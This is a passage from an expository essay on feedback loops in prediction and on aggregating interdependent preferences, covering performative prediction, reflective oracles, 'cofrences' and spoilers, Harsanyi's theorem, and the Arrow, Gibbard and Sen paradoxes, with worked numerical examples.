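Companies face the same loop when they retrain a predictive model on data that the model has influenced. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Other predictions become wrong because people act on them, as when a traffic app recommends a road as fast and drivers then jam it.

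Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. Stable models are therefore the fixed points of retraining, the models that retraining leaves unchanged. One of their examples closely resembles the first case of the 100 voters. The outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower, so retraining alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0.

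They prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

$$\varepsilon \, \frac{\beta}{\gamma} < 1.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how much the data shift when the model changes. The loss is the penalty for wrong predictions that training tries to minimize; $\beta$ limits how abruptly its gradient can change, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly it curves. For a forecast of a single number with squared error as the loss, $\beta$ equals $\gamma$, so the condition requires the response to have a slope between −1 and 1, as in repeated polling. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the assumptions fails, though it still may.

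It is easier to guarantee that a stable model exists. One exists for any finite $\varepsilon$ if the possible models form a closed, bounded and convex set and the loss is convex and continuous. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) notes that convergence to the stable model slows as the strength of the response approaches the limit of 1. Four rounds of polling cut an error to less than 1% of its original size when the slope is −0.3, but the same reduction takes 44 rounds when the slope is −0.9.

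Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that, above the limit, finding a stable model can be as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game, even if the response is linear and the loss is quadratic. Both problems are among the hardest in a class called PPAD. Goldberg (2011) explains in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* that every problem in this class has a solution, but it may be hard to find. In the worst case, any method that learns about the response only through retraining needs exponentially many rounds.

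This difficulty doesn't arise with the 100 voters because their poll is a single number. The pollster can always tell whether the right figure is higher or lower, so repeatedly halving the range will find it for any continuous response, however steep. The possible settings of a model with many parameters have no such simple ordering.

### Ways to make retraining settle

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can settle even when a model strongly influences its own data. Hardt assumes that the average outcome is the sum of a part that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a video, and a fixed multiple of the model's prediction, as in the response $0.7 - 0.3p$. Adding a penalty of strength $\delta$ for large predictions divides the next prediction by $1 + \delta$, so retraining converges if the slope of the original response is less than $1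 + \delta$ in absolute value.

The penalty also moves the fixed point. If the pollster with the mild avoiders used a penalty of strength 1, the announcements would settle at about 30% for A, while 61% of voters would choose A. This does no harm if only the relative sizes of predictions matter, as when a platform ranks videos by how long people will watch them, but it makes a published election forecast wrong. Anagnostides and colleagues also warn that too strong a penalty can eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

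If the response is a straight line, the pollster can correct for the penalty or do without it. Hardt proves that three consecutive predictions are enough to calculate the original fixed point. With the sharp avoiders, the first three announcements were 56%, 52% and 64%. The second change is −3 times the first, so the slope is −3, and the line with that slope meets the diagonal at 55%. The calculation works even though the announcements were moving away from 55%.

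In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) place no limit on how people respond. In their method, the company keeps its past models and picks one at random each time it makes a prediction. They call this mixture stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. Many common training methods guarantee that, over time, their average loss is almost as low as the best single model's in hindsight, whatever data arrive. This guarantee still holds when the models influence the data, and Farina and Perdomo use it to prove that the mixture of models from any such method is nearly stable. Their proof also covers several companies whose models affect the same data, such as competing navigation apps.

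One such method is to retrain on all past data instead of only the latest. The pollster would then publish the average of all past results. In the first case of the 100 voters, after an initial result of 40%, the announcements would be 40%, 55% and 50%, and later ones would approach 50%. The vote would keep switching between 40% and 70%. In the long run, no single fixed forecast would have a noticeably lower average squared error than these announcements, but whenever the pollster announced that one side was ahead, the other side would win.

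### Programs that predict one another

Computer programs can have the same problem when they predict one another or themselves. For example, a program that requests a prediction of its own output and then returns the opposite makes any definite prediction wrong, as a spoiler does. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) resolves the paradox with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle.

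Each query to the oracle is about whether a program will return 1 with a probability above some threshold. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is higher and no if it is lower, but it may answer at random if the two are equal. When the contrary program queries the oracle about itself with a threshold of one half, the oracle answers yes half the time. The program then returns 1 half the time, which is exactly the threshold, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

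The oracle can answer either way at the threshold, just as the avoiders are indifferent at a tie. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem to prove that such an oracle exists. Fallenstein and colleagues also show that agents who use the oracle to choose their best action play a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, the oracle's random answers replace the coin tosses. For some finite sets of questions, any method of finding Nash equilibria can supply the oracle's answers.

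The oracle would help the 100 voters because it gives a separate random answer each time someone asks. Suppose each of the 30 avoiders privately asks whether a randomly chosen voter is more likely than not to choose A, then votes for B if the answer is yes and for A if it is no. If the oracle answers yes two-thirds of the time, about 10 avoiders choose A. A randomly chosen voter then chooses A with a probability of exactly one half, so the oracle's answers are consistent. A's total usually stays within three votes of 50. When the pollster randomized a public announcement in the same proportions, A got either 40 or 70 votes because all the avoiders heard the same answer.

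## Preferences about how others fare or what the group decides

Avoiders care which option other people take, rivals care how well others do, and spoilers care what the group decides. These preferences can be circular, like a forecast that changes the vote it predicts. If Fay is happier when Greg is unhappy, and Greg is happier when Fay is unhappy, nobody can work out how happy either of them is without already knowing how happy the other is.

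### Utilities that contain other utilities

A utility is a number that stands for how much a person likes an outcome. Fay's utility could have two parts. One is personal and covers what the outcome does for Fay. The other is Greg's utility multiplied by a coefficient, which is positive if Fay wishes Greg well and negative if Fay wishes Greg ill. Abram Demski, who writes about AI alignment, calls such coefficients cofrences, short for "co-preferences". For a whole group,

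$$U = p + CU,$$

where $U$ lists everyone's utilities, $p$ lists their personal utilities, and $C$ is a table of cofrences with one row per person.

If Fay's cofrence for Greg is $a$ and Greg's for Fay is $b$, substituting one equation into the other gives

$$U_F = \frac{p_F + a\,p_G}{1 - ab}, \qquad U_G = \frac{p_G + b\,p_F}{1 - ab}.$$

Suppose an outcome gives Fay a personal utility of 9 and Greg one of 6. If they are rivals with cofrences of −0.5, Fay's utility is 8 and Greg's is 2. The numbers are consistent, because 8 is 9 minus half of 2, and 2 is 6 minus half of 8. Other cofrences give different results:

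| Fay's cofrence | Greg's cofrence | Fay's and Greg's utilities | Repeated updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 8 and 2 | Converges |
| −1 | −1 | No solution | Never settles |
| +1 | −1 | 7.5 and −1.5 | Circles |
| +2 | −2 | 4.2 and −2.4 | Moves ever further away |
| −2 | −2 | 1 and 4 | Moves ever further away |

If Fay and Greg each put a weight of −1 on the other's utility, Fay's equation requires the two utilities to add up to 9 and Greg's requires them to add up to 6, so there is no solution. If their personal utilities were both 9, the equations would be the same, and any two numbers that add up to 9 would be a solution.

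In the third row, Fay admires Greg, who resents Fay. There is exactly one solution, but updating does not reach it. If both start from their personal utilities, 9 and 6, the next estimates are 15 and −3, then 6 and −9, then 0 and 0, then 9 and 6 again. The follower and the avoider who lay down coins repeat a similar four-step cycle. Fay's and Greg's estimates would converge on the solution if they moved only halfway to each new estimate.

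If each person's cofrences, ignoring their signs, sum to less than 1, there is exactly one solution and repeated updating converges to it. Suppose two guesses about everyone's utilities differ by at most 10 for any one person. The personal parts are the same in both, so after updating, the difference for Fay is at most 10 times the sum of Fay's cofrences, again ignoring signs, which is less than 10. The same is true for everyone else, so updating brings the guesses closer together. Two different solutions could not get closer, because updating leaves a solution unchanged, so there is at most one. Repeated updating also keeps shrinking the distance between successive guesses, which makes them converge to a solution.

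The rule is stricter than necessary, because it depends on the units of utility. If Fay's cofrence for Greg is 2 and Greg's for Fay is 0.1, Fay fails the test. But utility has no natural unit, so we could multiply all of Greg's utilities by four. Fay's cofrence would then be 0.5 and Greg's 0.4, and both would pass. Bergstrom (1999) studied such systems in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, using the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices. In this setting, a matrix has a dominant diagonal if some choice of units makes everyone pass. Bergstrom extended the theory to infinitely many people, such as an endless line of generations who care about one another.

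A unique solution can still make no sense. In the last row of the table, Fay's utility is $-\frac{1}{3}p_F + \frac{2}{3}p_G$, so anything that benefits Fay personally makes Fay worse off. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, discuss a case where two people love each other with coefficients of 2. If one loses a unit of personal utility, the other should lose 2, then the first should lose another 4, and so on without limit. The equations still have a solution, in which the loss makes both people happier. Ray and Vohra call it absurd. They also mention a pair whose utilities are each the square root of the other's. Both utilities can be 0 or both can be 1, and the outcome doesn't determine which.

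### When rivals choose for themselves

Ray and Vohra study games in which each person's payoff depends on their own action and on other people's payoffs, but not directly on other people's actions. They prove that, under the following conditions, every Nash equilibrium is Pareto optimal, whether people love or hate one another. This means that no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Each person's payoff must be continuous in other people's payoffs, every combination of actions must lead to exactly one set of payoffs, and very large guesses about payoffs must shrink when people update them. The last two conditions must also hold when some people's payoffs are fixed.

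Fay and Greg, with cofrences of −0.5, show how this works. Each controls only their own personal utility and maximizes it. Any other combination of actions would lower Fay's personal utility by $d_F$ and Greg's by $d_G$. Fay would enjoy Greg's loss, but it would make up for Fay's own loss only if $d_F$ were no more than half of $d_G$. Likewise, Fay's loss would make up for Greg's only if $d_G$ were no more than half of $d_F$. Both conditions can hold only if $d_F$ and $d_G$ are zero.

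*Affective interdependence and welfare* (Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis, 2023) reaches the same conclusion under a different condition. When people misjudge one another's utilities and then update, at least one person's updated utility must always move by less than the original misjudgment, or in the opposite direction. For two people with constant coefficients $a$ and $b$, $ab$ must be less than 1. Repeated updating converges only if $ab$ is also greater than −1. If Fay adores Greg at +2 and Greg hates Fay at −2, they can therefore have a Pareto-optimal equilibrium even though their estimates of each other's happiness never settle.

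The result fails when mutual hatred is stronger. In an example that Ray and Vohra credit to Bergstrom, Hatfield and McCoy each enjoy up to one unit of whiskey and have cofrences of −2. As in the last row of the table, solving the equations shows that each one's own whiskey lowers their own utility. In the only equilibrium, neither drinks and both have a utility of 0. If both drank a full unit, each would have a utility of one third.

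Aggregation is easy when people feel only goodwill toward one another. Ray and Vohra show that if nobody's payoff falls when another person's rises, one set of payoffs is at least as good for everybody as any other, so there would be no conflict for an aggregation rule to resolve.

The theorem does not cover avoiders, because they care about what others choose. At the El Farol bar, for example, the equilibrium in which everybody randomizes is not Pareto optimal. Ray and Vohra don't claim that their kind of game is common. In the prisoner's dilemma, two people each do best by betraying the other but would both be better off if neither did. Ray and Vohra show that this game can be written in the same form as theirs, but at least one of their conditions then fails.

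Sharing a fixed supply also changes the result. Heifetz and colleagues consider two people who divide one unit of a good, where each person's personal utility is the logarithm of their share. Suppose Fay has 80% of the good and a cofrence of 0.5 for Greg, who cares only about himself. Both would be happier if Fay had two thirds and Greg had the rest. If they cannot make gifts, a central chooser could improve things for both. If they are rivals instead, each always wants more for themselves and less for the other, so any change that helps one hurts the other. Every division is therefore Pareto optimal, including one that gives Fay almost everything.

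### A spoiler in the total

One person can do the same to a whole group. The commenter Slider, in *All of Slider's Comments + Replies*, imagines a "consensus spoiler" who has a cofrence of −1 for everyone else. The spoiler objects whenever a change helps somebody and hurts nobody else, so no Pareto improvement is possible. Demski replied with a second version of the spoiler, who hates whatever the group chooses.

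The two versions affect a total differently. Suppose the group scores options A and B by adding up utilities, and everyone except the spoiler gives A a total of 10 and B a total of 4. Let $S$ be an option's total without the spoiler, and let $w$ be the weight the group gives the spoiler.

Slider's spoiler has a utility of $-S$, where $S$ is the others' combined utility. If the spoiler has weight $w$, the group's score is $(1 - w)S$. At a weight of 1, the spoiler cancels out everyone else and all options tie. At any higher weight, the group picks the option that the others like least.

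Demski's spoiler has a utility of $-W$, where $W$ is the group's own score. This is circular, but easy to solve:

$$W = S - wW, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W = \frac{S}{1 + w}.$$

When the spoiler has a weight of 1, A scores 5 and B scores 2. When the weight is 9, A scores 1 and B scores 0.4. A stays ahead at any weight because the spoiler's opposition weakens as A's lead shrinks.

The group has to solve the equation directly, though, because repeated updating finds the answer only if $w$ is less than 1. When $w$ is 2, A should lead by 2 points. But if the group starts with A's lead of 6 among the others and keeps updating, the lead becomes −6, then 18, then −30. The swings grow because the response is too steep, with a slope of −2, which is also why the polls with the sharp avoiders failed.

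A spoiler of this kind can oppose every group decision without disagreeing with any one member on everything. Suppose three people vote on three yes-or-no questions, and each says no to a different one. The majority says yes to all three. Someone who says no to all three disagrees with every majority decision but agrees with each member on one question.

### When everyone's voice has a fixed size

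Adding raw utilities rewards people who report large numbers, so many aggregation rules rescale the utilities first. One way is to scale each person's utilities so that their best and worst options differ by exactly 1. After this rescaling, Demski's spoiler opposes a narrow lead as strongly as a wide one.

Let $s$ be the gap between the highest and lowest totals among the others, and $r$ the same gap in the group's final score. The spoiler's rescaled utility is $-W/r$, apart from a constant that affects all options equally. So, apart from that constant,

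$$W = S - \frac{w}{r}W, \qquad \text{or} \qquad W\left(1 + \frac{w}{r}\right) = S.$$

The final score therefore ranks the options in the same order as $S$. Comparing the gaps on both sides gives $r + w = s$, so $r = s - w$. A gap must be positive to be rescaled, so a solution exists only if $w < s$.

In the example, $s$ is 6. At a weight of 2, the spoiler adds 2 points to B, and A still wins by 10 to 6. At a weight of 8, no outcome is consistent. If A is ahead, the spoiler adds 8 points to B, which then wins by 12 to 10. If B is ahead, the spoiler adds 8 points to A, which then wins by 18 to 4. If the options are tied, the spoiler is indifferent and adds nothing, so A wins by 10 to 4. Letting the spoiler add any number of points up to 8 to either option at a tie would fill the jump in its response, as Kakutani's theorem requires. Adding 6 points to B would then make the tie consistent, at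 10 to 10.

If the spoiler has the same weight as everyone else ($w = 1$), the rule fails only when the others are within one point of a tie. But a group most needs its rule to give an answer when a decision is that close.

Majority voting has the same weakness, since it reduces every preference to one vote. Suppose five people prefer A to B by 3 to 2, and a sixth is a spoiler who votes against the winner and abstains if the result is a tie:

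| Announced result | Spoiler's vote | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | B | 3–3 tie |
| B wins | A | A wins 4–2 |
| Tie | None | A wins 3–2 |

No announced result comes true. Breaking ties with a coin toss restores a consistent result, as long as the spoiler opposes whichever option is more likely and is willing to vote even when both are equally likely. At 50–50, the spoiler has no reason to prefer either option and so may as well vote for B, which creates the tie that leads to the coin toss. The drawback is that A now wins only half the time, when it would have won outright without the spoiler.

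A rule that gives ties to A also works, because A wins even though the spoiler votes for B. But if ties go to B, no result can be both certain and consistent.

One spoiler unsettles the vote only when the others are exactly one vote apart. If they split 4 to 1, A wins with or without the spoiler. In general, $k$ spoilers unsettle any lead of $k$ votes or fewer, so five would unsettle the 30 to 25 vote for plain writing over ornate.

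An election still produces a result, because people vote once and the count is final. The spoiler has to guess that result when voting, and may regret the vote. An AI system that keeps asking people what they want, and keeps adjusting, has no final count.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Slider argued that if the spoiler joined a group of 100 people who could agree on some choices, the group would be unable to form any choice function. Demski replied that the group could form any choice function it liked. They disagree about what the Pareto principle requires, which a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi makes precise.

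Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem for a fixed population and a finite set of outcomes. People and the group rank lotteries over these outcomes, and there are three conditions:

- The group's ranking obeys expected utility theory, so the group values a lottery at the average utility of its possible outcomes.
- Each individual's ranking does too.
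- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, the group ranks it at least as high, and strictly higher if it is better for someone.

The group's ranking must then match a sum of individual utilities, given a suitable choice of units for each person. The choice of units sets how much weight each person gets, and the theorem does not determine it. The theorem also uses information about how strongly people prefer one option to another, which Arrow's impossibility theorem does not use.

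The proof treats each option as a point whose coordinates are everyone's utilities. By the third condition, the group must be indifferent between two options at the same point, so its score depends only on the point. A coin toss between two options lies halfway between their points, and expected utility theory puts the group's score for the toss halfway between their scores. Other mixtures work the same way, in proportion to their odds. Only a weighted sum of the utilities, plus a constant, fits this pattern, so the group's score must take that form. The third condition then allows every weight to be positive.

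Adding Slider's spoiler makes the third condition almost empty. No option is ever better for someone and at least as good for everyone else, so every option is Pareto optimal. The group can still choose, but the Pareto principle no longer guides its choice. In the formula, if each of the others has a weight of 1 and the spoiler has a weight of 3, the others' utilities end up with a net weight of −2. The group then prefers whatever makes the others worse off, even though all the weights are positive, as the theorem requires.

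Demski also mentions a spoiler whose preferences are the opposite of one member's. This has almost the same effect, except that Pareto improvements are still possible when that member is indifferent.

The spoiler who opposes the group's own decision is less damaging. Suppose everyone else prefers A to B. If the group ranked B higher, the spoiler would also prefer A, and the group would be overriding a unanimous preference. If the group declared a tie, the spoiler would be indifferent and the others would still prefer A, so the third condition would again require the group to rank A higher. The only consistent outcome is that the group ranks A higher and only the spoiler prefers B, so the others' unanimous preference still determines the group's ranking.

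Demski suggests thinking of the group as a coalition, which has no reason to admit a spoiler. A version of Harsanyi's theorem allows negative weights, so the group could count a spoiler's support for an option against that option. But Demski thinks a weight of zero is enough.

Greaves notes that other critics of the theorem doubt whether a group's ranking should obey expected utility theory at all. For example, if each win in the five-player minority game is worth the same to every player, an equally weighted sum ranks a fixed split and a rota equally, but many people would call the rota fairer.

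Amartya Sen and John Weymark raise a different objection, that the utilities in the theorem describe how people rank lotteries and may not measure how well their lives go. Adding them up therefore may not give total well-being. Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no single precise scale until decision theory supplied one.

Greaves also interprets each person's ranking as what is better for that person, while Harsanyi interprets it as what the person prefers. These can differ for a rival. Greg's failure satisfies Fay's preference, but it is less obviously good for Fay. Greaves's reading may therefore exclude some ill will before aggregation.

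### Leaving some preferences out

In the 1970s, Harsanyi argued that utilitarians should explicitly exclude antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. In his view, the reason to satisfy other people's preferences is goodwill toward them, and goodwill toward Fay gives nobody a reason to help Fay hurt Greg.

In the same decade, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a broader distinction between personal preferences, which are about what one gets oneself, and external preferences, which are about what other people get. He objected to counting external preferences, even kind ones, because they make the weight of a person's interests depend on how others feel about that person.

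Suppose Greg cares only about Greg, and the group adds up everyone's utilities. If Fay has a cofrence of 0.5 for Greg, the total is $p_F + 1.5p_G$, so Fay's kindness makes Greg's interests count for more than Fay's own. If Fay's cofrence is −0.5, the total is $p_F + 0.5p_G$. If two people have cofrences of −0.5 for Greg, Greg's personal utility cancels out of the total. With a third, the total rises whenever Greg's personal utility falls. A widely disliked minority would be in the same position as Greg.

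Dworkin described this as a form of double counting. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that nothing is counted twice, because Fay's wish for Greg and Greg's own wish belong to two people and each counts once. Decision analysts have had a similar argument about altruism. *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* (Simon, Saari and Keller, 2020) reports that David Bell and Ralph Keeney argued for including only the value that others get from their own outcomes, to avoid double counting and endless loops. Simon and colleagues show that the loops can usually be resolved. They prefer to include everything the other person values, because this represents that person's preferences more faithfully. But they model what an altruist wants, which does not settle how much weight a group should give those wants.

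A stronger objection to Dworkin's wider rule is that it can override a unanimous choice. Suppose two parents and a child can take one of two holidays, and each parent has a cofrence of 0.8 for the child:

| | Each parent's personal utility | Child's personal utility | Personal total | Each parent's full utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Beach | 0 | 15 | 15 | 12 |

All three prefer the beach, but a rule that adds up only personal utilities sends them to the city.

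Excluding only ill will avoids this problem. Fay's personal utility is $U_F - aU_G$. If Fay wishes Greg ill, $a$ is negative, so a change that raises both their utilities must also raise Fay's personal utility, because Fay has to gain enough to make up for seeing Greg do better. So in a group of rivals, any change that everyone welcomes also raises every personal utility, and a rule that adds these up will favor it. The same is true of a group with both goodwill and ill will if the rule removes only the negative coefficients and each person's positive ones sum to less than 1. This favors Harsanyi's line over Dworkin's, at least for people whose utilities have this simple form.

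John Stuart Mill drew a similar distinction between a person's interests and mere preferences about other people's lives. Green (2019), in *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, formalizes it as a rule that a group may make any change its members want if the change damages no outsider's interests. An outsider's dislike of the change is not enough to block it. Green proves that, under certain assumptions, this rule and the Pareto principle allow exactly the same changes.

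One of these assumptions is that people never object to a change that serves their own interests at least as well and that everyone else likes. Rivals violate this assumption. Green also assumes that the options are varied enough, and shows why with an example in which four people share a dial. Two want it turned up, although a lower setting would serve their interests better, and the other two want it turned down, although a higher setting would serve theirs better. Mill's rule lets the first pair turn the dial up, because this serves the other pair's interests, and then lets the second pair turn it down for the same reason. The pairs could repeat these moves forever under Mill's rule, but neither move counts as an improvement under the Pareto principle.

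Avoiders are harder to classify. Harsanyi's test would count their preferences, because someone who wants an unusual writing style wishes nobody harm. Dworkin's might exclude them, because wanting a style that few others have is partly a preference about what others have. A rule that removed this part would treat an avoider as having no preference between plain and ornate styles.

Any of these exclusions also requires knowing people's reasons for their preferences, which they can hide. A spoiler who expects A to win can claim to like B, and a rival who wants someone to fail can present that wish as a concern about standards.

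## What the impossibility theorems say about nonconformists

Once a group has decided which preferences to count, it still needs a rule for combining them. Several theorems show that no rule can do everything people might reasonably ask of it. Most of them don't involve anyone who wants to differ from others, but one, about individual rights, depends on such a person.

### Cycles without avoiders

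Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol share one assistant that can write in a plain, ornate or chatty style. None of them cares what the others want.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Plain | Ornate | Chatty |
| Bob | Ornate | Chatty | Plain |
| Carol | Chatty | Plain | Ornate |

Plain beats ornate by 2 votes to 1, ornate beats chatty by 2 to 1, and chatty beats plain by 2 to 1. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. If the three voters keep switching to a style that beats the current one, they will never stop, like the company with 45 avoiders, even though none of the three is reacting to the crowd.

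In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting rules have similar trouble. His theorem covers rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group. It shows that no rule meets all of these conditions:

- The rule gives an answer for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The group's answer is a consistent ranking, so it contains no cycles.
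- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No dictator exists, meaning a person whose strict preferences always become the group's.

The proof uses Condorcet's cycle. Call a set of people decisive if the group adopts their preference even when everyone else has the opposite one. By the third condition, everyone together is decisive. Divide any decisive set into two parts. Suppose the first part ranks the options $x, y, z$, the second $y, z, x$, and everyone outside the set $z, x, y$. Both parts prefer $y$ to $z$, so the group does too. If the group also prefers $x$ to $z$, the first part has won on that pair against everyone else. If not, consistency requires the group to prefer $y$ to $x$, and the second part has won on that pair against everyone else.

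By the fourth condition, the winning part would also win on that pair whatever people thought of the third option. A similar argument shows that it wins on every pair, so this smaller set is decisive too. Repeating the division eventually leaves a single decisive person, who is a dictator.

*Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights* (Peleg, 1998) quotes Arrow later calling the result "quite embarrassing". Arrow could hardly imagine anyone objecting to the conditions about unanimity and dictators. He thought the fourth condition deserved another look, but also saw strong practical advantages in rules that satisfy it.

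A group that needs only a winner, and not a full ranking, faces a different problem, which is that people can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol vote on plain against ornate and then on the winner against chatty. If everyone votes honestly, plain wins the first vote and chatty the second, which is Ann's worst result. If Ann instead votes for ornate in the first round, ornate wins both votes, and she gets her second choice. In the early 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a rule picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance, and at least three options can win, then either the same person always gets their favorite or someone can sometimes gain by lying.

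### Rules that never jump

Another theorem is about rules under which a small change in what people want never causes a large change in the result. Suppose two people going for a walk together each prefer a compass direction, and they take the direction halfway between. But if one wants to go north (0°) and the other wants 179°, they walk almost due east, and if the second person's preference shifts to 181°, they walk almost due west.

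Chichilnisky (1979), in *On fixed point theorems and social choice paradoxes*, shows that every rule for such preferences has a defect of this kind if it treats people alike and respects unanimous wishes. For the two walkers, the proof counts turns. Suppose one person's favorite direction turns slowly through a full circle while the other's stays fixed. If the rule never jumps, the chosen direction also changes smoothly and ends where it began, so it makes some whole number of turns, $k$. Since the rule treats both people alike, $k$ is the same whichever of them turns. If both turn together, always agreeing, the chosen direction makes $2k$ turns. But it must also turn exactly once, because the rule respects unanimous wishes, and no whole number satisfies $2k = 1$.

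Counting turns in the same way also proves Brouwer's fixed-point theorem for a disc. The theorem doesn't hold for the circle around the disc's edge, because rotating the circle by a quarter turn moves every point on it. So if a guide announces which direction a walker will take, and the walker always sets off at right angles to it, the announcement is always wrong, even if the walker's direction varies smoothly with the announced one.

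Filling in the disc removes both problems. If the walkers can have weak wishes, or none, each wish becomes an arrow whose length shows its strength, and the pair can follow the average of their two arrows. Opposite wishes of equal strength cancel out, and the two stay where they are.

### Where a wish to differ fits in

Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem allow people to rank complete outcomes in any order for any reason, so they already cover an avoider's ranking. Adding avoiders to a group therefore creates no new impossibility, and the theorems still apply without them. Only spoilers fall outside the theorems, because they have no ranking to submit in advance.

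In one simple case, avoiders and followers are easier to aggregate than people with ordinary tastes. Suppose each person cares only about whether their wish comes true, and so divides complete outcomes into good and bad. In a vote between two outcomes, the margin is then the number of people who find the first good minus the number who find the second good. Majority voting therefore ranks outcomes by how many people find them good, and such a ranking can't contain a cycle.

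This ranking meets all of Arrow's conditions except the first, because it covers only people who sort outcomes into two classes. If ties are broken in a fixed order, nobody has a reason to lie either. For the 100 users who choose between plain and ornate, the equilibria with 50 users on each style rank highest, because all 100 users find them good. If people also rank outcomes within each class, their preferences can produce cycles again, as Ann, Bob and Carol's did.

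Asking about complete outcomes is hard in practice, because 100 users and two styles allow about $10^{30}$ of them. An avoider who cares only about their own style and how many others share it needs to consider 200 cases, but someone who cares which people share it may have to consider far more.

### Voting on one question at a time

A group can avoid long lists of outcomes by voting separately on each part. This can go badly wrong when people want to differ. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol now have an assistant each, and all three vote on the style of every assistant. Each would most like to be the only one with an ornate assistant, and each likes it least when all three assistants write alike. If everyone votes for the styles in their favorite outcome, plain wins every time:

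| Whose assistant | Ann's vote | Bob's vote | Carol's vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's | Ornate | Plain | Plain | Plain |
| Bob's | Plain | Ornate | Plain | Plain |
| Carol's | Plain | Plain | Ornate | Plain |

All three assistants are now plain, which is the outcome all three people like least. If the people voted on complete outcomes, they would unanimously reject this one in favor of any outcome in which one assistant differs from the other two.

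This can happen because the answer Ann prefers about Carol's assistant depends on the answers about the other two. If Ann's and Bob's assistants are both plain, Ann wants Carol's to be ornate so that the three don't all match. If each person instead had a fixed wish on each question, an outcome that everyone liked least would go against everyone's wish on every question and lose every vote.

Holding the votes one at a time and announcing each result prevents the worst outcome. If the first two assistants are alike, all three people will vote to make the last one different. But the order of the votes can then determine who gets the assistant that differs from the other two.

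### Two people and two shirts

In all of these examples, the group decides what everyone has. People often think each person should have the right to decide some matters, such as what to wear. In 1974 Gibbard showed that these rights can conflict even between two people, when one wants to match and the other wants to differ.

In Peleg's version of the example, two people each own a white shirt and a blue one, and each has the right to choose which to wear. Call them Nora, who wants to differ, and Matt, who wants to match. They rank the four complete outcomes as follows, with Nora's shirt first:

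| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | Blue, white | White, blue | White, white | Blue, blue |
| Matt | White, white | Blue, blue | Blue, white | White, blue |

Amartya Sen had proposed a way to build rights into an aggregation rule, which Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, explain. Suppose two outcomes differ only in Nora's shirt, and Nora prefers the first. The group must then reject the second whenever the first is available. Applied to both people, this rejects everything:

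| Nora's and Matt's shirts | Who can veto it | What that person prefers |
|---|---|---|
| White, white | Nora | Blue, white |
| Blue, white | Matt | Blue, blue |
| Blue, blue | Nora | White, blue |
| White, blue | Matt | White, white |

The vetoes form a cycle, as the moves do in matching pennies, but a vote would not. Both people prefer "blue, white" to "white, blue" and "white, white" to "blue, blue". They disagree about which of the two remaining outcomes, "blue, white" and "white, white", is better. A group could choose between those two by tossing a coin, but it would be choosing somebody's shirt for them.

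Peleg proves that there is no pure equilibrium in any procedure that lets Matt and Nora each decide their own shirt but gives neither any further power. Suppose there were one in which both wear white. Matt can't guarantee a match, so Nora must have a response to his strategy that makes the shirts differ. She prefers that outcome, so the supposed equilibrium isn't one. The same argument rules out the other three outcomes.

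If Matt could look at Nora's shirt before choosing, there would be an equilibrium. Nora would expect Matt to match and would choose white, because she prefers two white shirts to two blue ones. But Peleg counts this as a different set of rights, since Matt could then guarantee a match. Under the original rights, each person controls one shirt, and neither controls whether the shirts match, which is what they mainly care about.

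Peleg does not consider the case a paradox in game theory, because both people can choose at random. If random choice is not acceptable, Peleg suggests changing the rights. Peleg and Storcken (2001), in *Nash Consistent Representation of Constitutions*, describe which distributions of rights can be put into practice so that a pure equilibrium exists whatever people prefer.

### Sen's paradox needs unanimity as well

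Sen's paradox, published in 1970, involves a prude and a lewd person who disagree about who should read a book. The lewd person most wants the prude to read it, would next prefer to read it themselves, and least wants it to go unread. The prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it than let the lewd person do so.

The lewd person would rather read the book than leave it unread, so their right rules out "nobody reads it". The prude would rather leave it unread than read it, so the prude's right rules out "the prude reads it". This leaves "the lewd person reads it", which the Pareto principle rules out because both people prefer "the prude reads it".

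Without the Pareto principle, Sen's example produces no contradiction, and the lewd person reads the book. In Gibbard's example, every outcome for Nora and Matt is ruled out even without that principle. But Gibbard's example needs stronger rights than Sen's, which give each person a say over only one pair of outcomes. If Nora had a say only when Matt wore white, and Matt only when Nora wore blue, two of the four outcomes would survive.

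A rule like Dworkin's, which ignores preferences about other people's lives, also affects the two paradoxes differently. In Sen's case, the rule keeps the lewd person's wish to read the book and the prude's wish not to, and both can be satisfied. In the shirt case, it leaves Nora with no preference to count, because the color she wants depends on Matt's.

### Protecting only unconditional preferences

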